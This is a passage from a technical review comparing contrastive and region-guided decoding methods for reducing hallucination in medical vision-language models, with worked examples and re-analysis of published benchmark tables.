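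Researchers have developed more specialized scores to deal with this. The CheXbert classifier labels each report for 14 categories, including common chest conditions, and evaluators compare the labels for the model's and radiologist's reports. RadGraph extracts findings, body parts and the relations between them, so it can record that an effusion is on the left side. RaTEScore compares the medical terms in two reports, accounting for synonyms and negation. These scores are more informative than word overlap, but a single overall score can still combine a drop in invented findings with a rise in omissions.

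DoLa's opposite results on closed questions and reports are compatible. A closed question names the finding, so the model only has to answer yes or no, whereas in a report it has to mention the finding unprompted. A method that made the model less likely to affirm findings could therefore improve its yes/no answers while causing its reports to omit more findings that are present. This would explain the lower recall, but not the higher CHAIR.

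### When the answer is not in the image

On the questions that test medical knowledge, DoLa made LLaVA-Med-1.5 slightly better and M3ID made it worse. This is consistent with how the two methods work. M3ID subtracts a prediction made without the image, which still draws on the language model's medical knowledge. When a question names a condition and asks how doctors treat it, the model can find the right answer without the image, so the subtraction penalizes that answer. DoLa compares predictions from earlier and later layers, both made with the image, and aims to strengthen facts that emerge in the later layers.

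Neither method can supply a fact the model never learned. *MEDA*, a 2026 paper on editing a model's internal activations, makes the related criticism that earlier editing methods struggle to capture the visible signs of disease and the principles of diagnosis.

Questions about patient history are a harder case for methods that strengthen the image. In a simplified model, the logit for an answer is the sum of contributions from the question (q), the history (h) and the image (v). VCD's noise removes only the image's contribution:

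$$z_{\text{clean}} = q + h + v, \qquad z_{\text{noised}} = q + h$$

$$z_{\text{VCD}} = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{clean}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{noised}} = q + h + (1+\alpha)\,v$$

At a contrast strength of 1, VCD doubles the weight of the image and leaves the weight of the history unchanged. Suppose the question is whether a shadow on the lung is new. The history mentions an old scar, which favors "no" by 1.5 logits, while the image favors "yes" by 1. Greedy decoding answers "no". VCD doubles the image's contribution to 2 logits and answers "yes", which is the error these questions test for.

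M3ID has the same weakness because its contrast branch also contains the history. PAI gives the image more attention, which leaves less for the notes. The language prior and the patient's notes both influence the answer through the language side of the model, so a method that reduces errors caused by the prior can increase errors caused by ignoring the notes.

Giving the image more weight can't by itself explain the loss on LLaVA-Med, because DoLa and OPERA don't do that and also lowered the score. The model itself may be part of the reason. Yan, He and colleagues tested it on ProbMed, which pairs many of its questions about a scan with a version that names a false detail. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both correctly. LLaVA-Med scored 17.9% overall, while random guessing would score 32.1%. On questions about the type of scan, it scored 5.5%, while guessing would score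 25%.

A model scores zero on a pair of questions if it gives both the same answer, so a strong bias toward "yes" or "no" would explain a result this low. The scoring program also marks any reply that contains neither "Yes" nor "No" as wrong, even if the model answered correctly in other words. In either case, LLaVA-Med's answers did not reliably indicate what the scans contained, so a decoding method that reweights its predictions had little reliable information to use.

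## Do the results hold for other medical models and datasets?

VCD also did poorly on medical questions in three other studies by different research groups, scoring below greedy decoding on closed questions in 18 of 19 comparisons. Results for DoLa and OPERA varied much more. On one test, DoLa raised one model's score by 7 points and lowered another's by 6. OPERA, which gave LLaVA-Med-1.5 its largest gain in MedHEval, made the same model much less accurate in another study.

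### Three medical models on two tests

*VGS-Decoding* (Kolli, Dukre and colleagues, 2026) tested VCD, DoLa, OPERA and its own method on three medical models. LLaVA-Med has 7 billion parameters. CheXagent has 3 billion and was trained specifically on chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. Google's MedGemma has 4 billion and covers many types of medical image.

The researchers used 451 questions from VQA-RAD and 13,121 from MIMIC-Diff-VQA, a set of questions about how a patient's chest X-rays differ over time. The table shows the overall score with greedy decoding and the change in points with each method. VGS is the researchers' own method.

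| Test and model | Greedy | VCD | DoLa | OPERA | VGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, LLaVA-Med | 53.64 | −5.93 | −6.30 | −4.59 | +4.11 |
| VQA-RAD, CheXagent | 49.24 | −1.46 | −1.69 | −1.57 | +0.86 |
| VQA-RAD, MedGemma | 56.32 | −1.87 | +7.06 | +1.95 | +8.16 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA, LLaVA-Med | 35.39 | −2.06 | +0.29 | −5.25 | +4.47 |
| MIMIC-Diff-VQA, CheXagent | 57.79 | −4.37 | −2.77 | −5.04 | +0.12 |
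| MIMIC-Diff-VQA, MedGemma | 43.16 | +0.45 | +5.39 | +2.24 | +9.12 |

The overall score combines accuracy on closed questions with recall on open ones, which is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Recall doesn't penalize additions, so a model that answers "right lung and left lung" gets full marks when the correct answer is "right lung". Nearly two-thirds of the MIMIC-Diff-VQA questions are open, so most of the overall score doesn't penalize invented findings. The overall score can also hide opposite effects. VCD's small gain on MedGemma combines a 3.4-point rise in recall with a 4.8-point fall in closed accuracy.

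The VQA-RAD results cover only 251 closed questions. CheXagent answered six fewer correctly with VCD and five fewer with DoLa, which could easily be chance. LLaVA-Med answered 25 fewer correctly with DoLa, a drop too large to be easily explained by chance unless about two-thirds of all its answers switched between right and wrong. Three of the fifteen closed scores, including LLaVA-Med's 61.20% with VCD, don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 251, so they may be averages or copying mistakes.

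### A gentler contrast

Visual Grounding Score Guided Decoding (VGS) runs the model on the original image and a noised copy, as VCD does. The difference is in how it combines the two predictions. If a token's probability is p with the original image and p′ with the noised one, its visual grounding score is

$$\text{VGS} = \frac{p-p'}{p+p'}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. It is positive for a token that noise makes less likely, negative for one that noise makes more likely, and close to zero for words such as "the". The method then multiplies the original probability by a factor based on the score:

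$$p_{\text{final}} \propto p \times \max(1+\alpha\,\text{VGS},\ \delta)$$

α is 1 by default, and δ is 0.01, which keeps the factor from reaching zero. Suppose an X-ray shows fluid around the right lung, and the model has to name the side. The numbers are invented.

| Next word | p | p′ | VGS | Factor | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.13 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| right | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.51 |
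| both | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

For "right", the score is (0.40 − 0.20) / (0.40 + 0.20) = 0.33, so the method multiplies 0.40 by 1.33 to get 0.53. The product for "left" is 0.43. The method then rescales the probabilities to add up to one, which puts "right" ahead by 10 percentage points, so greedy decoding changes its answer to "right".

VCD would also choose "right" here, but it makes larger corrections in general. With α at 1, and leaving aside the floor δ and VCD's plausibility constraint, the two formulas reduce to

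$$p_{\text{VGS}} \propto \frac{2p^2}{p+p'} \qquad p_{\text{VCD}} \propto \frac{p^2}{p'}$$

VCD's expression has no upper limit as p′ approaches zero, whereas VGS can at most double a probability. This protects confident answers. In the most favorable case for a rival word, it holds all the remaining probability, 1 − p, and gets a factor of 2, while noise raises the top word's probability to 1. The rival then wins only if

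$$2(1-p) > \frac{2p^2}{1+p}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p^2 < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

So VGS can't replace a word if the model gives it a probability above about 71%, while VCD with β at 0.1 can replace a word with a probability of up to 91%. If the model correctly gives "right" 75% and "left" 25%, and noise shifts these to 95% and 5%, VCD switches to "left" and VGS keeps "right".

Like VCD, VGS still favors an error if the model has misread the image and noise hides the part it misread.

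VGS improved all six overall scores. CheXagent barely improved. It got one more closed VQA-RAD question right, and on MIMIC-Diff-VQA its closed accuracy rose by 0.5 points while its recall fell slightly. LLaVA-Med's gain on VQA-RAD was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

Kolli and colleagues attribute VGS's advantage over VCD to its multiplicative formula, but their experiments don't isolate the formula's effect. In their test of components, the results for fixed-weight contrast are identical to VCD's main results. VCD used its own diffusion noise and VGS used a mixture of Gaussian and Poisson noise, so the difference could come from the noise. In the same test, they report a gain of 0.68 points from the score "without reweighting", but they don't explain how a score could change an answer without being applied.

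VGS's developers also ran the rival methods themselves. They used the recommended settings for VCD and DoLa and reported no tuning for medical images. This is a reason to trust VGS's lead less, but it doesn't explain why the same DoLa settings helped MedGemma and hurt LLaVA-Med.

### MedGemma's low starting score

The gains on MedGemma are the largest in the comparison, but its greedy score looks low. With greedy decoding, it answered 61.75% of the closed VQA-RAD questions correctly, while Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) gives 69.1%, also without random sampling.

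The two figures aren't directly comparable. Google counted only yes/no questions and split VQA-RAD differently, because the standard split puts some images in both the training and test sets. Google also used VQA-RAD in developing MedGemma, so the model may have been trained on some images in the standard test set. If anything, that should make the standard test easier for it.

DoLa added 27 correct closed answers and VGS added about 30. Matching MedGemma's published accuracy would take about 18 more correct answers, so more than half of each gain may only restore the model's normal performance. A poorly chosen prompt could cause this shortfall, for instance if the model opened with an explanation and the scoring program missed its answer. The gains fit this explanation, because DoLa achieved most of VGS's improvement on VQA-RAD without altering the image, and OPERA helped too. The results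 therefore have a plausible explanation other than better use of the image.

Newer general models have much higher baseline scores than the medical models in these tests. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, three-quarters of which contained a mismatched image, a false premise or a misleading suggestion. LLaVA-Med scored 7.5%, MedGemma's 4-billion-parameter version 27.0%, and Qwen3-VL, a general model of the same size, 64.2%. On the ordinary questions alone, MedGemma scored 51.2% and Qwen3-VL 64.8%. That gap of nearly 14 points is larger than any gain from decoding in Kolli and colleagues' comparison.

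### Decoding methods in two studies of retrieval

Two studies of retrieval-augmented generation also tested decoding methods. Retrieval gives the model relevant text, such as reports on similar images, along with the question. Both teams compared decoding methods with their own retrieval systems, so neither had a reason to favor one decoding method over another.

*MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaVA-Med-1.5 on yes/no questions that GPT-4 wrote from medical reports and captions. The datasets are the two chest X-ray collections, eye scans from Harvard-FairVLMed, and pathology images from Quilt-1M and PMC-OA. The table shows accuracy in percent.

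| Decoding | IU-Xray | MIMIC-CXR | Harvard-FairVLMed | Quilt-1M | PMC-OA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, rule not stated | 75.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 | 62.8 | 59.3 |
| Greedy | 76.9 | 78.3 | 82.5 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| Beam search | 76.9 | 81.6 | 80.9 | 63.5 | 56.3 |
| DoLa | 78.0 | 81.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 | 57.7 |
| OPERA | 70.6 | 69.3 | 71.4 | 60.5 | 55.3 |
| VCD | 69.0 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 61.4 | 55.1 |

VCD and OPERA scored below greedy decoding on all five sets. DoLa improved results on chest X-rays, as it did for the same model in MedHEval, but not on eye scans or pathology.

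On the eye scans, whether VCD and DoLa improved results depends on the baseline. VCD scored 3 points higher than the unmodified model and DoLa 14 points higher, but they scored 17 and 6 points lower than greedy decoding. Greedy decoding scored almost 20 points higher than the unmodified model, which may have used sampling.

DoLa's gain on MIMIC-CXR also came with a lower F1 score, which fell from 86.75 to 85.73. F1 can be written as

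$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \text{errors}}$$

where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers. Higher accuracy means fewer errors, which would raise F1 if TP stayed the same. TP must therefore have fallen, and the gain came from more correct "no" answers. This supports the suspicion from MedHEval that DoLa makes LLaVA-Med-1.5 less ready to say "yes". Ordinary beam search produced the same combination of higher accuracy and lower F1 without comparing any layers.

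*Making medical vision-language models think causally across modalities with retrieval-augmented cross-modal reasoning* (2026) also compares its method with DoLa, OPERA and VCD on LLaVA-Med-1.5. It reuses the *MMed-RAG* questions and experimental framework, so it isn't an independent check.

In *HeteroRAG*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025) used a more recent medical model, Lingshu-7B, and included M3ID in their comparison. The table shows how many more or fewer closed questions each method answered correctly than greedy decoding, calculated from the paper's accuracies.

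| Test | Images | Questions | Greedy accuracy (%) | VCD | M3ID | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Radiology | 272 | 72.8 | −3 | 0 | +10 |
| SLAKE | Radiology | 416 | 83.7 | −8 | −3 | −6 |
| OmniMedVQA | Radiology | 1,200 | 74.9 | −18 | −1 | −15 |
| DME-VQA | Eye | 1,311 | 81.9 | −21 | −1 | −34 |
| OmniMedVQA | Eye | 1,200 | 80.8 | −5 | 0 | −8 |
| PathMMU | Pathology | 598 | 57.4 | −3 | +1 | −12 |
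| PathVQA | Pathology | 3,391 | 77.4 | −79 | −27 | +118 |
| Quilt-VQA | Pathology | 343 | 49.3 | +12 | −12 | +60 |

M3ID changed the total by three answers or fewer on six of the eight tests, as its formula predicts for very short answers. In MedHEval, Chang and colleagues also counted the position from the start of the answer, and they mention no offset for the question. M3ID's loss there therefore probably came from longer answers or from a difference in how the two runs picked their tokens.

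With greedy decoding, Lingshu scored about what guessing would on Quilt-VQA's yes/no questions. DoLa gave it 60 more correct answers, raising its score to 66.76%, but may have done little more than push it toward the more common answer. LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-V-7B, two unrelated models, both scored exactly 66.18% on this test, and two larger models both scored 68.22%. Such matches would be likely if each model gave the more common answer to nearly every question. DoLa's gain on PathVQA is more convincing, because Lingshu started well above chance and the test is large.

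AvisC had little effect on Lingshu, with net changes between −4 and +7 answers per test.

### Agreement on closed questions

The next table shows how often each method scored above, level with, or below greedy decoding on closed questions. It combines results from Kolli and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, and Chen, Liao and colleagues.

| Method | Comparisons | Above greedy | Level | Below greedy |
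|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 19 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| DoLa | 19 | 7 | 0 | 12 |
| OPERA | 11 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| M3ID | 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Many of the differences are small, and some comparisons share a model or a dataset. Even so, VCD failed to improve results too consistently for one laboratory or one test to explain it. Its only gain was on Quilt-VQA, where Lingshu performed close to chance. Both of OPERA's gains and two of DoLa's seven were with MedGemma.

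### Mixed results for written reports

Chen, Liao and colleagues had Lingshu write chest X-ray reports for 1,624 MIMIC-CXR cases and 296 from IU-Xray. M3ID did better on this task, where its contrast has time to grow over the course of a report. The table gives RaTEScore, which compares the medical terms in two reports.

| Decoding | MIMIC-CXR | IU-Xray |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 53.3 | 58.0 |
| Beam search | 50.0 | 65.3 |
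| VCD | 53.4 | 63.0 |
| M3ID | 54.4 | 62.4 |
| DoLa | 53.0 | 58.0 |

The gains on IU-Xray are large, but beam search, which is not a contrastive method, achieved larger ones. On MIMIC-CXR, M3ID had the highest score of the five, but it beat greedy decoding by only about a point. For notes on eye scans, M3ID scored below greedy decoding on all three measures of word overlap, while DoLa scored above it.

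M3ID's advantage didn't hold on another model. *CCD* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compared decoding methods on MAIRA-2, a model designed to write chest X-ray reports, using 2,461 MIMIC-CXR cases. M3ID scored below greedy decoding on both RaTEScore and RadGraph, apparently by a wide margin. Its RaTEScore was 43.8, compared with 50.8 for greedy decoding.

With VCD, MAIRA-2's RaTEScore fell by a point and its RadGraph score fell from 16.2 to 15.9, but its CheXbert score over 14 conditions rose from 10.6 to 15.5. Its reports agreed with the radiologists' more often about which conditions were present, but matched them slightly less well on the details. OPERA changed the scores in the same directions, but by less.

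The MAIRA-2 baseline is weak too. The *MedGemma Technical Report* quotes a RadGraph score of 34.6 for MAIRA-2, more than twice the 16.2 that Zhang, Meng and colleagues measured. Differences in the test cases and scoring may account for part of the gap. But MAIRA-2 was built to use clinical notes and earlier reports, and their test gave it only a single frontal image.

For LLaVA-Med-1.5, Xia and colleagues report only word-overlap scores. DoLa beat greedy decoding on all nine scores across three sets of reports, but so did beam search. VCD scored lower than greedy decoding on eight, and OPERA on all nine. None of these studies counts invented and omitted findings separately, so a higher score doesn't show that a method reduced hallucination.

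### Testing the explanations

Kolli and colleagues suggest that existing methods fail because medical answers are short and use specialized terms, which aggressive corrections easily damage. If vocabulary were the main problem, scores should drop less on closed questions, since the answer is often just "yes" or "no". But on VQA-RAD, LLaVA-Med's scores dropped more on closed questions than on open ones, by 7.7 points versus 3.6 with VCD and 10.0 versus 1.7 with DoLa. The explanation fits CheXagent's results better. On MIMIC-Diff-VQA, DoLa and OPERA left its closed accuracy almost unchanged but lowered its recall on open questions by 4.3 and 7.9 points.

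Short answers explain why M3ID has so little effect, but not why other methods make results worse. POPE answers are just as short, yet VCD often raised accuracy there by answering "yes" more often. OPERA should match beam search on short answers, but it scored 12 points lower on MIMIC-CXR in the *MMed-RAG* comparison, so either the answers were long or something else lowered its score.

OPERA's settings may partly explain why it gained almost 6 points on chest X-ray questions in one study and lost 6 to 9 in the other. Chang and colleagues weakened the default penalty for LLaVA-Med-1.5, while Xia and colleagues may have kept it. The questions also differed, so only a rerun with both settings on the same questions would show whether the settings caused the difference.

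Kolli and colleagues attribute VGS's negligible gain on CheXagent to the model's training on the same kind of data. They argue that a model that already performs well on MIMIC-CXR has less to correct. Consistent with this, VCD hurt CheXagent more on MIMIC-Diff-VQA than on VQA-RAD. But VGS also gained less than a point on VQA-RAD, where CheXagent's recall on open questions was only 22%, which left plenty of room for improvement. MedGemma is a clearer counterexample, because Google also trained it on MIMIC-CXR, yet its gain on MIMIC-Diff-VQA was the largest of all.

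Weak baselines explain some of the most striking gains, including DoLa's on Quilt-VQA and probably part of those on MedGemma. But a low baseline doesn't guarantee a gain. LLaVA-Med answered only 48.4% of the closed MIMIC-Diff-VQA questions correctly, and DoLa slightly lowered that score.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues partly blame radiology images being grayscale, whereas researchers developed most of these methods using color photographs. But pathology slides are usually in color, and VCD still lost 3 to 4 points on both pathology sets in *MMed-RAG* and 2 on PathVQA.

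The type of noise is a more likely cause in VCD's case. The answer to a radiologist's question usually depends on one small area, such as the edge of a lung. Heavy noise hides that area, but it also hides the ribs, the heart and everything else that identifies the picture as a chest X-ray. The subtraction then favors words that fit chest X-rays in general, whether or not the finding is present. A more useful contrast would remove only the evidence for the finding, as methods that target a region of the image try to do.

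This can't be the whole explanation, since DoLa and OPERA add no noise and also made LLaVA-Med worse on VQA-RAD. It remains untested even for VCD. The simplest test would be to swap the noise used in VCD's and VGS's formulas and run both on the same questions.

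## Can the contrast be redesigned for medical images?

The contrast can probably be redesigned for medical images, but the evidence is limited. Several teams have replaced VCD's noise across the whole image with a contrast that hides only the relevant part of a scan, and another has added a separate image classifier. All report gains over ordinary decoding. In two of the studies, most of the gain disappeared when the region or the classifier's output was random, so the medical information seems to help. But each method's developers ran its main tests, and a rival team that retested one method on other models found almost no benefit.

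### Hiding the finding, not the whole scan

Chest X-rays have low contrast, and signs of disease can be faint and confined to a small area, as Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) point out in *CWCD*. To see why that matters, treat the lead of "yes" over "no" as a sum of contributions from the text (q), the area with the finding (f) and the rest of the image (b). VCD's noise removes both f and b from the contrast branch. Hiding only the area removes f:

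$$z_{\text{VCD}} = q + (1+\alpha)(f+b) \qquad z_{\text{region}} = q + b + (1+\alpha)f$$

Suppose a scan shows a small pneumothorax, which is air that has leaked around the lung. The text favors neither answer, the thin edge of the lung favors "yes" by 1 logit, and the otherwise healthy chest favors "no" by 1.5. Greedy decoding answers "no" by 0.5. With α at 1, VCD doubles both image contributions and answers "no" by 1. If the distorted image hides only the edge of the lung, only that contribution doubles, and the answer becomes "yes" by 0.5.

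The same arithmetic produces a false "yes" if the model mistakes a skin fold for the edge of a lung. VGS, the medical method by Kolli and colleagues, softens VCD's correction but still adds noise to the whole scan.

### ARCD: a region marked in advance

Anatomical region-guided contrastive decoding (ARCD) needs a mask that marks the relevant anatomy. An expert or a segmentation program can supply it. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Anatomical Region-Guided Contrastive Decoding*, use it as follows:

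1. Convert the mask to the model's grid of image tokens.
2. For the contrast branch, multiply the embeddings of the marked tokens by 0.01, which almost erases them. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token.
3. Triple the attention given to the marked tokens relative to all others.
4. Combine the two predictions, with γ at about 1.5:

$$z_{\text{ARCD}} = \gamma \log p_{\text{full}} - (\gamma-1)\log p_{\text{hidden}}$$

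This is VCD's formula with a contrast strength of 0.5. Step 3 resembles PAI, except that it raises attention only to the marked region.

The tests used Phi-3.5V-Med, a small general model that the team had trained further on medical images. The questions came from SLAKE, from a chest X-ray set called MIMIC-Ext-VQA, and from OBScan, the team's own collection of eye ultrasound scans. The table shows overall scores for closed and open questions together, with greedy decoding as the baseline. The published percentages are consistent with 254 questions per dataset, so the last column uses that figure to convert each gain into a number of answers.

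| Model version and test | Greedy | VCD | ARCD | Gain in answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medical training, MIMIC-Ext-VQA | 47.24 | 48.43 | 50.79 | 9 |
| General medical training, SLAKE | 50.00 | 50.79 | 55.11 | 13 |
| General medical training, OBScan | 61.81 | 62.99 | 65.75 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned on the test's own data, MIMIC-Ext-VQA | 69.29 | 69.69 | 77.95 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned on the test's own data, SLAKE | 82.28 | 81.10 | 83.07 | 2 |
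| Fine-tuned on the test's own data, OBScan | 89.76 | 89.76 | 92.13 | 6 |

ARCD scored higher in all six comparisons, but most of the gains are small. The gain of 22 answers is statistically significant unless about half or more of the answers switched between right and wrong. The gain of 9 is significant only if fewer than about 21 answers switched.

The greedy baseline also lacks the mask, so part of the gain may come from the location the mask provides rather than from the contrast. Drawing a box around the region on the image improved scores on all three datasets, though ARCD generally did better than cropping or masking. On MIMIC-Ext-VQA, giving the model the region's label instead of its outline produced two-thirds of ARCD's gain. On OBScan, the label alone lowered the score from 61.8 to 53.1, which Liang and colleagues attribute to unclear abbreviations.

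Some of OBScan's masks outline abnormalities, such as cloudiness inside the eye. Such a mask reveals to the model that an abnormality is present, and nobody would have one for a scan that hasn't been read yet.

### CAST: finding the region by hiding it

CAST avoids the need for annotations. Lu, Dukre and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Anatomy-guided Spatial-Temporal Decoding for Annotation-Free Hallucination Mitigation in Medical VLMs*, first have a segmentation model called MedSAM3 propose up to 16 regions. The vision-language model then writes a draft answer with greedy decoding. For each region m, CAST hides that part of the image in two ways, by blurring it and by filling it with an average value. It measures how far the draft's log probability falls each time (the causal effect, CE) and computes

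$$\text{score}(m) = \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{blur}} + \text{CE}_{\text{mean}}}{2} - \lambda\,\text{area}(m) - \mu\,\text{Var}(\text{CE}_{\text{blur}}, \text{CE}_{\text{mean}})$$

The second term favors small regions. The third penalizes regions where blurring and filling give different results, since the effect may then come from the blur or the fill itself. Both λ and μ are 0.1.

Suppose the question is "Is there fluid around the left lung?" and the draft answer is "yes", with a probability of 0.60. The numbers are invented, and "area" means the share of the image.

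| Hidden region | Area | "Yes" when blurred | "Yes" when filled | Average fall in log probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base of left lung | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Whole left lung | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Heart | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Right lung | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.63 | −0.02 | −0.05 |

Hiding the base of the left lung gives falls of ln(0.60/0.24) = 0.92 and ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.10. Hiding the whole left lung gives the same falls but a larger area penalty, so CAST chooses the base.

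CAST then runs the model twice for each token, once normally and once with attention to the chosen region suppressed, and combines the predictions using ARCD's formula with a γ of 1.5. If "yes" has a probability of 60% in the normal run and 22% in the second, the combined probability is 78%.

This example shows a weakness in CAST's selection rule, which picks the region that best supports the draft, whether or not the draft is right. If the model has mistaken a normal shadow for fluid, hiding the shadow makes "yes" less likely, so CAST selects the shadow and the contrast strengthens the false answer. On a yes/no question, the contrast can correct the draft only if suppressing attention has a different effect from hiding the pixels, or if hiding the chosen region makes the draft more likely.

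The last step is a contrast between decoding steps. CAST subtracts half of the previous position's scores from the current ones:

$$z_{\text{final}}^{(t)} = z_{\text{region}}^{(t)} - 0.5\, z_{\text{region}}^{(t-1)}$$

Lu and colleagues intend this to suppress words that are likely only because of the preceding text. But the previous scores were for a different position in the sentence, and the first word has no previous scores to subtract.

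They tested CAST on 1,061 SLAKE questions and 2,134 about MIMIC-CXR X-rays. These are the overall scores for two of the three models:

| Model and test | Unmodified | VCD | ARCD | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, SLAKE | 58.74 | 59.83 | 58.79 | 60.86 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, MIMIC-CXR | 54.54 | 55.54 | 55.15 | 58.37 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B, SLAKE | 48.59 | 49.01 | 47.39 | 50.93 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B, MIMIC-CXR | 45.98 | 46.04 | 46.11 | 51.63 |

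The paper calls its baseline "standard decoding" but doesn't say whether it is greedy. That may be one reason VCD does slightly better than the baseline here, when it almost always scored below greedy decoding on closed medical questions elsewhere.

CAST's gains come mostly from closed questions. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions rose from 62.5% to 73.3%, or 45 more correct answers, while its recall on open questions fell from 39.6% to 36.5%. Lu and colleagues tuned how strongly to raise or lower attention inside and outside the region, but don't say which questions they used for tuning. If they used the test questions, the reported gains are too high.

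The largest gains in the paper are for the third model, Phi-3.5V-Med, whose overall score rises from 47.24 to 59.22 on MIMIC-CXR and from 50.00 to 59.25 on SLAKE. But the scores for the unmodified model, VCD, DoLa and OPERA are identical to those in the ARCD paper, which are consistent with a test set of 254 questions per dataset. CAST's SLAKE score is consistent with the full 1,061 questions, so at least the SLAKE comparison uses different sets of questions. Phi-3.5V-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision also have the same closed accuracy with CAST, 81.49%, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

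ARCD, by contrast, was barely effective in these tests. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the annotated boxes, which covered 39% of the image on average, compared with 7% for CAST's regions. In one example, the box covered the entire right lung, and ARCD missed a thin catheter that CAST found with a much smaller region. With a large box, the contrast branch loses most of the image, much as it does with VCD's noise.

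The best evidence for CAST comes from tests of its components on Phi-3.5V-Med, apparently all on the same SLAKE questions. The contrast between steps scored 53.9 by itself. Adding the region contrast raised the score to 59.3, but a randomly chosen region raised it only to about 54.9. Most of the region contrast's benefit therefore depends on which region is chosen. The random-region test is close to the control that Bendre and colleagues recommend, which replaces the contrast with an unstructured change.

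Lu and colleagues say CAST takes nearly the same total time as DoLa, but they give no timings. Their estimate assumes the masks are prepared in advance, and CAST may have to score 32 altered images before it starts answering.

### CMID: letting attention choose

Contrastive mutual information decoding (CMID) uses the model's own attention to find the image region. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (*CMID*, AAAI 2026) designed it to correct two problems in LLaVA-Med-1.5. The model attends more to the question than to the image, and its attention to the image is scattered. Given an X-ray with an enlarged heart, it put 73% of its attention on the text and much of the rest on the abdomen, and reported no obvious abnormality.

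CMID works as follows:

1. Average the attention maps of all layers, giving more weight to layers whose attention is concentrated. Image tokens with above-average attention form the focus area.
2. Run the model with the focus area hidden, and again with only the focus area visible.
3. Adjust the normal prediction using both:

$$z_{\text{CMID}} = z_{\text{full}} + R\,[\alpha\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{hidden}}) - \beta\,(z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{only}})]$$

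Here α is 1 and β is 0.3. As in M3ID, a difference in log probability estimates how much information part of the input gives about a word. In the simplified model of the X-ray, the two differences are f and b, so the result is

$$z_{\text{CMID}} = q + (1+\alpha R)\,f + (1-\beta R)\,b$$

With R at 1, CMID doubles the influence of the focus area and cuts that of the background to 70%.

R, the reliability score, is meant to limit the damage from a poor focus area. It compares how much the prediction changes when each part is missing:

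$$R = \frac{I_{\text{hidden}}}{I_{\text{hidden}} + I_{\text{only}}}$$

Each I is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the normal prediction and the prediction from that view. This measures how much the focus area influences the answer, but not whether the model has read the area correctly. For example, a skin fold that leads the model to report a pneumothorax would get a high R.

The table shows LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy on closed questions, in percent:

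| Test | Greedy | Beam search | VCD | M3ID | CMID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 62.87 | 65.07 | 62.50 | 59.19 | 66.87 |
| SLAKE | 54.81 | 56.49 | 56.01 | 52.88 | 58.01 |
| PathVQA | 68.65 | 71.00 | 66.87 | 64.63 | 71.97 |

CMID beats greedy decoding by 3 to 4 points on closed questions and by 1 to 5 points in recall on open ones. Beam search, which uses no contrast, achieves more than half of the improvement on closed questions. CMID leads beam search on these questions by 1 to 2 points, or about 5 answers on VQA-RAD, 6 on SLAKE and 33 on PathVQA. The paper's headline gains are percentages relative to the best rival's score, so the 2.77% gain on closed VQA-RAD questions is the same as the 1.8-point lead over beam search.

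Scores also rose for four other medical models, though the gain on VQA-RAD was smallest for the strongest of them, HuatuoGPT-Vision, at 1.7 points.

Removing any one component lowered the scores. Without the reliability score, for example, accuracy on closed VQA-RAD questions fell to 64.7%, still above greedy decoding but slightly below beam search. Zhu and colleagues didn't test a random focus area, so it isn't clear how much the choice of area matters. They report that a noisy focus area, usually from an ambiguous image, sometimes caused CMID to give a wrong answer where the unmodified model had been right.

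CMID takes only 12% longer per token than greedy decoding because it computes its two corrections once and stores them. However, its formula defines new corrections for each word. Reusing the first ones would do little harm in a one-word answer, but in a longer answer it would keep favoring words that suited its beginning.

### Med-VCD: a cheaper contrast branch

In *Med-VCD*, Mahdavi, Khodakaramimaghsoud and colleagues (2025) try to avoid the second run. They keep about 80% of the tokens at each step, favoring those that matter most for the image, and merge the rest. For the contrast branch, they hide half of the image tokens at random and send the embeddings to the output head, skipping all the layers of the language model. They combine the two predictions with VCD's formula and constraint, at a contrast strength of 0.3. They also reduce attention to tokens that attract too much of it.

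This contrast branch seems unlikely to reveal much. It skips the layers where the model combines the image with the question and the text so far, so its predictions can't contain much of a language prior. They resemble DoLa's early-layer predictions, which are almost flat in some newer models.

The abstract reports an average gain of 13% in factual accuracy and 6% in hallucination accuracy. The 13% matches the average gain in percentage points on five sets of yes/no questions, measured against LLaVA-Med-1.5 with its default decoding:

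| Test | Default | Greedy | Med-VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU-Xray | 75.47 | 76.88 | 90.56 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 75.79 | 78.32 | 82.95 |
| Harvard-FairVLMed | 63.03 | 82.54 | 88.73 |
| Quilt-1M | 62.80 | 64.72 | 73.52 |
| PMC-OA | 59.28 | 58.61 | 65.31 |

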